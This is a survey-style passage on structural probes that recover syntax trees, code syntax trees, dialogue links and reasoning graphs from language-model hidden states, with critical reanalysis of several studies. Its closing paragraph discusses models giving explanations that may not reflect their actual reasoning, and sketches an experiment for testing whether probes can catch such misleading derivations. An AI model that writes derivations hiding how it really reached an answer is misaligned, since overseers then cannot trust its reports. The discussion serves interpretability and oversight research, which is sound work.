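Agarwal and colleagues took the second approach and tested whether a model's probe score predicts its performance on grammar. Of their 32 open-weight models, 21 process text from left to right, seven process the whole sentence at once, like BERT, and four are versions of T5, which combines both designs. The smallest has 14 million parameters.

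They trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal version of it, and a probe that uses the same kind of linear map but is trained to pick out each word's governor, so its score is a UAS. A control probe measures the general quality of the hidden states. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. If the control probe predicted performance on grammar as well as the syntax probes did, a correlation between that performance and a syntax probe would be weak evidence about syntax.

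Agarwal and colleagues measured performance with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of a thousand sentence pairs each, grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models,

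accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

and repeated the regression with the control probe's score as a second predictor. The table shows results for the structural probe alone. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relation, and for single phenomena it includes a correction for testing thirteen of them.

| Part of BLiMP | Slope β₁ | p-value | Variation explained (adjusted) |
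|---|---|---|---|
| All phenomena | 0.133 | 0.117 | 5% |
| Anaphor agreement ("herself" or "himself") | 0.165 | 0.019 | 27% |
| Binding (which noun "herself" refers to) | 0.398 | 0.106 | 18% |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | −0.421 | 0.106 | 18% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 1% |
| Filler-gap ("what" and its original position) | −0.028 | 1.0 | none |

A model with a UUAS ten points higher would have a predicted BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher, and this difference could be due to chance. The orthogonal probe gave almost the same result, with a slope of 0.127, while the slope for the governor probe was zero. Subject-verb agreement and filler-gap sentences, which seem to depend most directly on the tree, showed no relation with any of the probes.

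The exception is anaphor agreement, for which both the structural and the orthogonal probe had a significant slope. Agarwal and colleagues consider this result likely to be spurious. They argue that single correlations of this kind can't be trusted, because the control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. They also suggest that the models may be too close to a perfect score, since most get well over 90% of the anaphor pairs right. But the control doesn't explain the anaphor result, because its slope on those pairs was near zero and the slopes of the two syntax probes stayed significant after the control probe's score was added to the regression.

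The comparison across models is less decisive than it may appear from the p-values. The published slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the overall slope. The models' UUAS on these sentences varies by roughly 15 points, so a slope of 0.30 would correspond to a 4.5-point difference in accuracy, more than half the range between the weakest and strongest models. The data are therefore compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. The 32 models also aren't independent, because they include four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5.

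Agarwal and colleagues also compared sentences within each model. For the four hardest sets of agreement and filler-gap pairs, they chose the edge that should matter most, such as the one from "guests" to "donate". They checked how often the model got the pair right when the structural probe found this edge, and wrong when it didn't. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, about as often as they would if they were unrelated. For example, if the probe found the edge in 60% of sentences and the model got 70% of pairs right, unrelated outcomes would match in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of cases.

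A last test compared the UUAS of sentences from correctly judged pairs with that of sentences from incorrectly judged pairs. Only eight of BLiMP's 67 sets had a significantly higher UUAS for the correctly judged pairs in at least five models.

### Why probe scores may not predict grammar

Some of the weak correlations may well arise because BLiMP is too coarse or too easy. It counts each pair as right or wrong, so a model that barely prefers the grammatical sentence scores the same as one that strongly prefers it. Where nearly all answers are right, there are too few errors to predict, as with BERT's 16 or 17 agreement failures in *Derivational Probing*. But this doesn't explain the results on the hardest sets, where accuracy varies widely between models and the critical edge still fails to predict the outcome.

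The probe may also miss the mechanism the model uses. All three syntax probes were linear, while the edits that changed BERT's predictions most came from non-linear probes. Dropout also had a large effect on whether a probe matched what the model used. Agarwal and colleagues chose each layer by its score on treebank sentences, but AlterRep suggests that a good layer for decoding information may not be one where that information affects the output.

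A more basic problem is that a left-to-right model chooses between "donate" and "donates" using its hidden state at "waiter", before it computes the vector for "donate". The probe needs that vector to find the edge from "guests" to "donate", so it could find the edge even if the model hadn't identified the subject in time, or miss it even if the model had. This applies to the agreement pairs in 21 of the 32 models.

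Finally, the decodable tree may not determine the model's choice. To choose between "donate" and "donates", a model needs the number of the subject and some way to ignore the noun in the relative clause, but not the distances between all the words. The AlterRep results fit this explanation, because a single feature was enough to change the verb. The results from Sashida and colleagues also fit, because disabling attention heads that link verbs to prepositions affected BLiMP performance more than disabling heads that link verbs to the nouns the treebank attaches to those verbs.

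The 32-model comparison and the editing experiments can differ without contradicting each other, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative finding "preempts" the causal question. If every model relied on the tree and represented it well enough for BLiMP, small differences in UUAS would not predict accuracy, yet damaging the tree would still lower each model's accuracy. The editing experiments indicate that BERT uses something close to tree distance when it fills in a masked word in certain ambiguous sentences, but they cover only a few hundred template sentences and models from 2018 and 2019. The 32-model comparison mainly shows that a higher UUAS is not a reliable sign of better grammar. Editing the newer models' representations at the word before the verb, with probes trained for that position, would show more directly whether their choices in BLiMP depend on the structure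 that probes find.

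## Probing for trees and graphs in code, dialogue and reasoning

Programs, conversations and proofs also consist of parts that depend on one another, and researchers have looked for these structures in language models using the same scoring and decoding procedure as for sentences. But an utterance in a conversation spans many tokens, and a loop in a program has no token of its own, so neither corresponds to a single hidden state. Most of these structures also have no treebank, and some aren't trees. The table shows the choices researchers have made for four kinds of material.

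| Material | Nodes | Source of the scores | Gold structure | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | tokens and the constructs around them | vectors of neighbouring tokens | a parser for the programming language | repeated splitting |
| Dialogue | utterances | average attention between their tokens | human annotation | Eisner's algorithm |
| Routes through a tree | numbered nodes | vectors of the numbers in the model's answer | the tree in the prompt | none |
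| Proofs | statements | average vector of a statement's tokens | the proof | thresholds |

### Syntax trees of programs

An abstract syntax tree shows how a program nests its constructs. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that includes two lines of Python, "selected = element" and "break". The four tokens are the leaves of the tree. An "assignment" inside an "expression_statement" contains the first three, a "break_statement" contains "break", and a "block" contains both statements. These constructs have no tokens of their own, so a spanning tree over the four tokens would leave them out.

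AST-Probe solves this by rewriting the tree as three lists. The first step is to make the tree binary. A construct with only one part merges with that part, so "expression_statement" and "assignment" become one node. An unnamed extra node groups "=" with "element", so that no node has three parts. The lists then contain the following:

- **d** has a number for each pair of neighbouring tokens, the height of the lowest node that contains both. Here it is (2, 1, 3).
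- **c** has the label of that node. Here it is ("expression_statement-assignment", none, "block").
- **u** has a label for each token that forms a construct by itself. Here only "break" has one, "break_statement".

To rebuild the tree, the decoder splits the tokens at the largest number in d, the 3 between "element" and "break", and c gives the label "block" for the node above the split. The decoder then splits the left part at the 2 between "selected" and "=", and finally separates "=" from "element". Only the order of the numbers matters, so (0.7, 0.2, 5) would give the same tree. Any list of numbers without ties produces a well-formed tree, and n tokens need only n − 1 scores instead of one for every pair.

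The probe maps each hidden state h to Bh, a vector of 128 numbers. The squared distance between the mapped vectors of neighbouring tokens predicts d, their difference predicts the label in c, and each token's own mapped vector predicts u. For d, training only has to get the order right, so the loss compares pairs of gaps between tokens:

L = Σ max(0, 1 − sign(dᵢ − dⱼ) × (d̂ᵢ − d̂ⱼ)), summed over pairs of gaps i and j

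where d̂ is the prediction. A pair adds nothing once the gap with the larger true number also has the larger prediction, by at least 1. A further penalty keeps the rows of B perpendicular and of length 1, so B projects vectors onto a subspace but can't stretch them.

The probe was trained on 20,000 code snippets per language, with gold trees from a standard parsing tool. A predicted construct counts as correct if its label, first token and last token match the gold tree. The example has four gold constructs. If the probe predicts three and gets two of them right, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 57%. The table shows F1 at each model's best layer, with the layer number in brackets.

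| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, input vectors only | 35.7% | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 37.1% (10) | 36.4% (11) | 46.9% (11) |
| CodeBERT | 75.1% (5) | 71.9% (5) | 81.3% (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5% (4) | 72.0% (4) | 82.2% (5) |
| CodeT5 | 70.2% (7) | 67.1% (6) | 77.9% (8) |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8% (4) | 64.6% (5) | 78.5% (4) |
| RoBERTa | 68.4% (5) | 65.8% (8) | 76.5% (5) |

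CodeBERTa has six layers and the others have twelve. Training adds about 30 points or more in every model, so the probe doesn't learn to parse from the tokens alone. Surprisingly, RoBERTa, which learned from English text, beats CodeBERTa, which was trained on code, in two of the three languages. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa can capture the syntax of code. Another possibility is that the task requires little knowledge of a particular programming language. Code marks much of its structure with visible tokens such as "if", "for" and brackets, so a hidden state that records which tokens are nearby may be enough for many constructs. A probe trained on the identities of the few tokens around each gap would show how many constructs can be recovered this way.

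F1 was highest when the subspace had 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the models store syntax compactly. But unlike the structural probe, AST-Probe can't shrink directions unrelated to syntax, so irrelevant information enters the distances as the subspace grows. With all 768 dimensions, B would only rotate the vectors and leave every distance unchanged. The range therefore shows which size suits this probe best, and directions outside the subspace may also encode syntax.

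### Dialogue

In a conversation, an answer depends on a question and an acknowledgement on the remark it acknowledges. Li, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, looked for such links in the attention weights of BART, whose encoder has 12 layers with 16 heads each. They used STAC, a corpus of chats between players of an online game, in which annotators had linked the utterances, each usually a clause and at most a sentence.

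Li and colleagues score a pair of utterances by averaging all of a head's attention weights between the tokens of one utterance and the tokens of the other. If the first has five tokens and the second has four, the score is the average of 20 weights. Averaging keeps long utterances from getting high scores just because they have more tokens.

Speakers can't respond to something that nobody has said yet, so Li and colleagues set half of the scores to zero and let each utterance attach only to an earlier one. As with StructLens, no cycle can form under this rule, and each utterance could simply attach to its highest-scoring predecessor. But the links might then cross, as in this invented chat:

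1. "Does anyone have wood?"
2. "Whose turn is it?"
3. "I have some wood."
4. "It's yours."

In a dialogue where the third utterance answers the first and the fourth answers the second, the two links cross. Li and colleagues decode with Eisner's algorithm, which allows only projective trees (those without crossing links), so it cannot include both links. About 6% of the links in STAC's tree-shaped dialogues are non-projective.

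Li and colleagues then have to choose one of the 192 heads. If they have annotated dialogues, they choose the head that does best on them. Otherwise, they choose the head whose trees have the highest average score per link, either once for the whole corpus or separately for each dialogue. They also train BART further to put shuffled utterances back in order.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Each utterance attached to the previous one | 56.8% |
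| BART, one head for all dialogues, no annotation | 56.6% |
| BART trained on ordering, one head per dialogue, no annotation | 57.2% |
| BART trained on ordering, head chosen on 50 annotated dialogues | 59.3% |
| BART trained on ordering, best head on the test set | 59.5% |
| Best supervised parser | 73.8% |

Most of these results are about the same as the baseline, which uses no model. Even the head chosen with hindsight beats it by less than three points. But the heads find some links that the baseline can't. After the training on ordering, the trees contained 20% of the true links between non-adjacent utterances, and 44% of the non-adjacent links in the trees were correct. The original BART did almost as well (20% and 41%), so the extra training helped little here.

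All these scores are for text whose correct division into utterances was given. When a program divided the text instead, it found the utterances with an F1 of 94.8%, but the best practical method's score fell from 59.3% to 52.2% and the baseline's from 56.8% to 48.9%. Small errors in finding the nodes cause larger errors in the links, but this problem hardly arises in sentences with clear word boundaries.

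Some of the dialogues also don't fit a tree. In 48 of the 109 test dialogues, at least one utterance depends on more than one earlier utterance, for example because it responds to two people at once. A tree has to drop at least one link for each of the 79 such utterances, so even a perfect tree decoder would miss 7% of the gold links in the test set. On a different 48 dialogues, whose gold structure is a projective tree, the method with 50 annotated dialogues reached 68.1%, compared with 62.0% for the baseline.

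### Routes through a small tree

The gold structure is certain when the prompt itself contains a tree, whereas annotators can disagree about the structure of a conversation. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put binary trees with three or seven nodes in the prompt and labelled the nodes with random numbers. The model had to give the shortest path from one node to another, and in half of the 1,000 examples the path had to go through a third node. For example, suppose node 5 is the root and has children 0 and 3, node 0 has children 6 and 2, and node 3 has children 4 and 1. The shortest path from 6 to 4 is then 6, 0, 5, 3, 4.

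Dawes and colleagues took the hidden states of the numbers in the model's final answer. They reduced them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept ten directions, which cover about 90% of the variance in most layers, to leave the probes less room to fit noise. On the reduced vectors x they trained two probes:

- The distance probe is a matrix B with up to five rows, and ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ predicts the tree distance between two nodes. This is ordinary distance, not squared distance, so it can't match a tree with seven nodes exactly.
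- The depth probe is a linear regression that predicts a node's depth from its position along a single direction.

They tested six models, and the table shows four of them. The distance error is the mean squared error in edges on new examples, and the last column is the correlation between predicted and true depth. Both come from the best layer.

| Model | Correct paths | Distance error | Depth correlation |
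|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The first three are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Among these, the distance error is lower for the more accurate models. Within a model, the probes also do better on examples that the model solves. Dawes and colleagues see this as a sign that the models use the structure.

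A simpler explanation is that the distance probe detects positions in the answer. On a shortest path, two nodes that are k places apart in the answer are also k edges apart in the tree. In the path 6, 0, 5, 3, 4, the ends are four places and four edges apart. The two distances therefore match in every correct answer with one start and one destination. Among correct answers, they differ only when a path doubles back, as in 6, 0, 2, 0, 5, where 6 and the second 0 are three places but one edge apart. Position could also explain the link with accuracy, because consecutive numbers in a wrong answer may not be neighbours in the tree. The baseline in *H-Probes* can't separate the two explanations, because shuffling the nodes also destroys the match with position. Testing the probe only on pairs for which the two distances differ would separate them. Depth is less exposed to this problem because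 it falls and rises again along a path, but the probes predict it only moderately well.

The transfer results fit either explanation. Dawes and colleagues applied the probes, without retraining, to trees of depth 3 and 4 with up to half the nodes missing. The distance correlation stayed high in the middle and later layers, while the depth correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that distance depends only on the relative position of two vectors, while depth needs a fixed reference point at the root. A probe that measured position in the answer would also transfer well to larger trees.

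### Removing the tree directions

To test whether the models use these directions, Dawes and colleagues removed them from the hidden states. For the 14B reasoning model, they combined the five dimensions of the distance probe with the direction of the depth probe. At layer 31, they subtracted each hidden state's projection onto this six-dimensional subspace, and the model then generated its answer again. They compared this with removing four other things:

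1. six random dimensions
2. the first six principal components of the whole chain of thought
3. the first six principal components of the node numbers
4. the entire hidden state

On problems that the model had solved before, removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy about as much as removing the main components of the chain of thought. Removing the components of the node numbers lowered it somewhat more, and removing random dimensions lowered it less. Removing the hidden state reduced accuracy to zero.

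The subspace clearly matters more than random dimensions, but this doesn't show that its importance comes from the tree. The probes can only use the ten main components of the node vectors, so their six dimensions contain a large part of what distinguishes one node from another, perhaps including the numbers themselves. Removing six random dimensions from within those ten components would be a closer control.

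Dawes and colleagues next studied 400 chains of thought per model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They asked a language model which earlier steps each step directly depends on, and represented each step by the average hidden state of its tokens. On correctly solved problems, the 14B reasoning model reached a correlation of 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth, and the 14B chat model 0.26 and 0.52. The paper describes the structure as weaker than in the tree task, which is true for distance. The depth correlations, however, are higher than the 0.37 in the table above, though that figure includes wrong answers. Later steps tend to be deeper, so a probe could get part of the depth correlation from the order of the steps.

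The reasoning model failed 20 (5.5%) of the 364 problems it had previously solved when the distance subspace was removed, compared with 10 (2.7%) when random dimensions were removed. It failed only 16 when depth was removed as well, so differences of this size may be noise. The effect was much clearer in the chat model, which failed 33.8% of its previously solved problems without the distance subspace and 6.2% without random dimensions.

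On HiBench, a benchmark of tasks about hierarchies, the depth probe again did better than the distance probe, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.37. Removing the probe's subspace left the number of correct answers to the 82 questions about common ancestors at 33, but 16 correct answers became wrong and 16 wrong answers became correct. Removing random dimensions instead made nine correct answers wrong and eleven wrong answers correct. The subspace affects the answers, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs it to answer correctly.

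### When a tree must drop an edge

The steps of a GSM8K solution can form a tree. In one problem, Ernesto is 11, and in three years Jayden will be half his age. Ernesto will then be 14, so Jayden will be 7, which means Jayden is 4 now. The graph of this solution has five statements and four edges from premises to conclusions. "Jayden will be 7" has two premises, so the graph breaks the rule that every node in a dependency tree has at most one governor. Reversing the edges turns the graph into a tree with the answer as its root.

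Reversing the edges doesn't help if one statement supports two conclusions that meet again later. Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, give an example from ProofWriter, a dataset of small logic puzzles in English. In part of it, Fiona is cold, cold people are green, green people are young, and people who are both green and young are smart. It follows that Fiona is smart.

These four statements have four edges: "cold" to "green", "green" to "young", "green" to "smart" and "young" to "smart". A tree over four nodes has only three edges, so any tree decoder must drop at least one of the true edges, whatever the scores are. If it drops only the edge from "green" to "smart", the result is a chain in which being young is enough to be smart.

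The full structure is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which a node can have any number of incoming and outgoing edges as long as no path leads back to its start. To describe such a graph, Zhong and colleagues use three properties:

- The depth of a statement shows how far along the proof it is. They find the longest path from the statement to the final conclusion and subtract its length from the greatest such length in the graph. This gives 0 for "cold", 1 for "green", 2 for "young" and 3 for "smart".
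- The distance between two statements is the length of the longest directed path between them. Between "green" and "smart" it is 2, by way of "young", although an edge joins them directly. If no directed path exists, the distance is undefined.
- Adjacency is 1 if an edge joins the two statements and 0 otherwise.

In this example, all the depths and distances are the same as in a simple chain from "cold" to "smart". Only adjacency shows that "smart" also depends on "green".

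The probes are linear, with one weight for each number in the hidden state. The depth probe learns to rank statements one level apart, and the other two predict distance and adjacency from the absolute difference between two vectors. Here are some made-up predictions for the example:

| Pair | Gold edge | Predicted distance | Predicted probability of an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, green | yes | 1.1 | 0.9 |
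| green, young | yes | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| young, smart | yes | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| green, smart | yes | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| cold, young | no | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| cold, smart | no | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The decoder works in three steps:

1. Order the statements by predicted depth and let every possible edge run from the shallower to the deeper one. The deepest, "smart", is the final conclusion.
2. Give every other statement its most probable outgoing edge. This yields "cold" to "green", "green" to "young" and "young" to "smart".
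3. Add every remaining edge whose predicted distance is below one threshold and whose probability is above another. With thresholds of 2.5 and 0.5, this adds "green" to "smart" and nothing else.

The first two steps alone would produce a tree, and the third adds back the edge that a tree can't include. No cycle can form, because every edge leads to a deeper statement. But the number of edges now depends on the thresholds, which Zhong and colleagues choose on a separate set of examples, so the decoder can add too many or too few. In their tests on Qwen3-14B, recall was consistently higher than precision, which means the decoder tended to add too many.

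### What the reasoning probes find

To get a statement's vector, Zhong and colleagues gave the model the puzzle's facts and rules followed by that one statement, then averaged the hidden states of the statement's tokens. The probes did much better on these vectors than in three baselines. Scores were low without the facts and rules, lower with word counts or similar features in place of hidden states, and close to chance with the gold depths, distances and edges shuffled.

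These baselines show that the facts and rules matter, but not that the model derives the statement from them. A premise such as "Fiona is cold" repeats a sentence of the puzzle word for word, while a conclusion such as "Fiona is smart" doesn't. A model that only detects this repetition could separate the shallowest statements from the rest. The first baseline can't rule this out because it has no puzzle sentence for the statement to repeat. A better test would give the model the same facts without the rules.

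The order of the statements may also explain most of the reconstructed edges. In the test set, an edge joins 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs whose depths differ by one, but only 1,173 of the 11,878 pairs whose depths differ by two to five. Linking every pair one level apart, using the correct depths, would therefore give 90% precision and 82% recall on these pairs, for an F1 of 86%. Edges that skip a level, like the one from "green" to "smart", make up 18% of the edges. Accuracy on those edges would be the best evidence that the hidden states encode more than an order.

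In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the scores for all three properties rise quickly in the early layers, peak across a broad band of intermediate layers and then decline slightly. In one test case, the decoder recovered five of six edges at layer 22. The probes place shallow statements best at earlier layers and deep ones best at later layers. Edges that skip more levels also become recoverable later. This would make sense if the model applied the rules one after another, although deep statements may also differ from shallow ones in other ways. Scores rose with the size of the Qwen3 model up to about eight billion parameters. At four billion, models trained for reasoning or to follow instructions scored only slightly higher than the base model.

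### Correct answers and steering

Zhong and colleagues compared puzzles that the model solved with puzzles it got wrong or didn't finish. Probe scores were only slightly higher for the solved puzzles, and the two groups overlapped so much that you couldn't tell from a single puzzle's score whether the answer was right.

They also reconstructed the graph while versions of Qwen3 4B were solving ProofWriter puzzles, GSM8K problems and programming tasks from the TACO dataset. They did this at up to 16 points, from the start to 8,192 tokens. The graph's F1 tended to rise before the share of correct answers did, and the versions with better graphs ended up with more correct answers. The pattern was clearest for ProofWriter. It doesn't necessarily reveal anything hidden, though, because a model that writes out intermediate conclusions gives the probe more text to work with, and it normally writes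 them before the answer.

Steering tests more directly whether the structure affects the answer. Zhong and colleagues found where a partial solution by Qwen3-4B mentioned statements from the gold graph. They shifted the hidden states of these mentions slightly at layer 21 to bring the probes' output closer to the gold graph, then recomputed everything after the edit and let the model continue. The model solved 47 of 363 problems without steering, and 63, 71 and 73 under three steering settings.

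The model's answers therefore respond to the directions that the probes use. But as with edits towards a correct parse, the gold graph contains information about the right solution, and a probe can pass on more of that information than the structure alone. The method also requires the problem's graph to be known. Even in the best setting, four in five problems remained unsolved.

### Gold graphs and the model's own reasoning

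A sentence has a grammatical structure whether or not a model represents it, but a reasoning problem may have several correct solutions with different graphs. Suppose Ernesto is 11, and in 3 years Jayden will be half Ernesto's age. The gold graph for Jayden's current age includes the step "Ernesto will be 14", but you can also get the answer, 4, by subtracting 3 from 11 and halving the result. If a model solved the problem this way, a poor match with the gold graph wouldn't indicate poor reasoning. A good match wouldn't prove that the model had followed the graph either, because a hidden state can encode that a statement is true and easy to derive even if the model didn't use it.

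The source of the graph affects how serious this is. ProofWriter's proofs follow from explicit rules, so a model has fewer other ways to reach the answer. For GSM8K, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 mini extract the graph from the dataset's worked answer, which the probed model didn't write. For TACO, a program built the graph from a reference solution in Python, with edges that show which lines depend on which variables, loops and conditions. A model might solve the same task with another algorithm. Dawes and colleagues come closer to the model's own reasoning, because their GSM8K graphs describe steps that the probed model wrote. But another language model judged how those steps depend on each other, and the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

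Zhong and colleagues look inside the model partly because a written explanation may be incomplete or composed after the fact. If a probe could recover the model's actual dependencies, people could use it to check whether an explanation is honest, but existing probes can't do this yet. Researchers have to supply the statements that serve as nodes, so the graph can't include a step that the model takes but never mentions. The probes also learn from gold graphs of correct solutions, and no experiment described here tests them on explanations known to be misleading. Researchers could create such cases by hiding the answer in the prompt and selecting solutions in which the model relies on it but writes out an ordinary derivation. If the decoded graph looked the same as for an honest derivation, the probe would be tracking the text and couldn't detect the deception.
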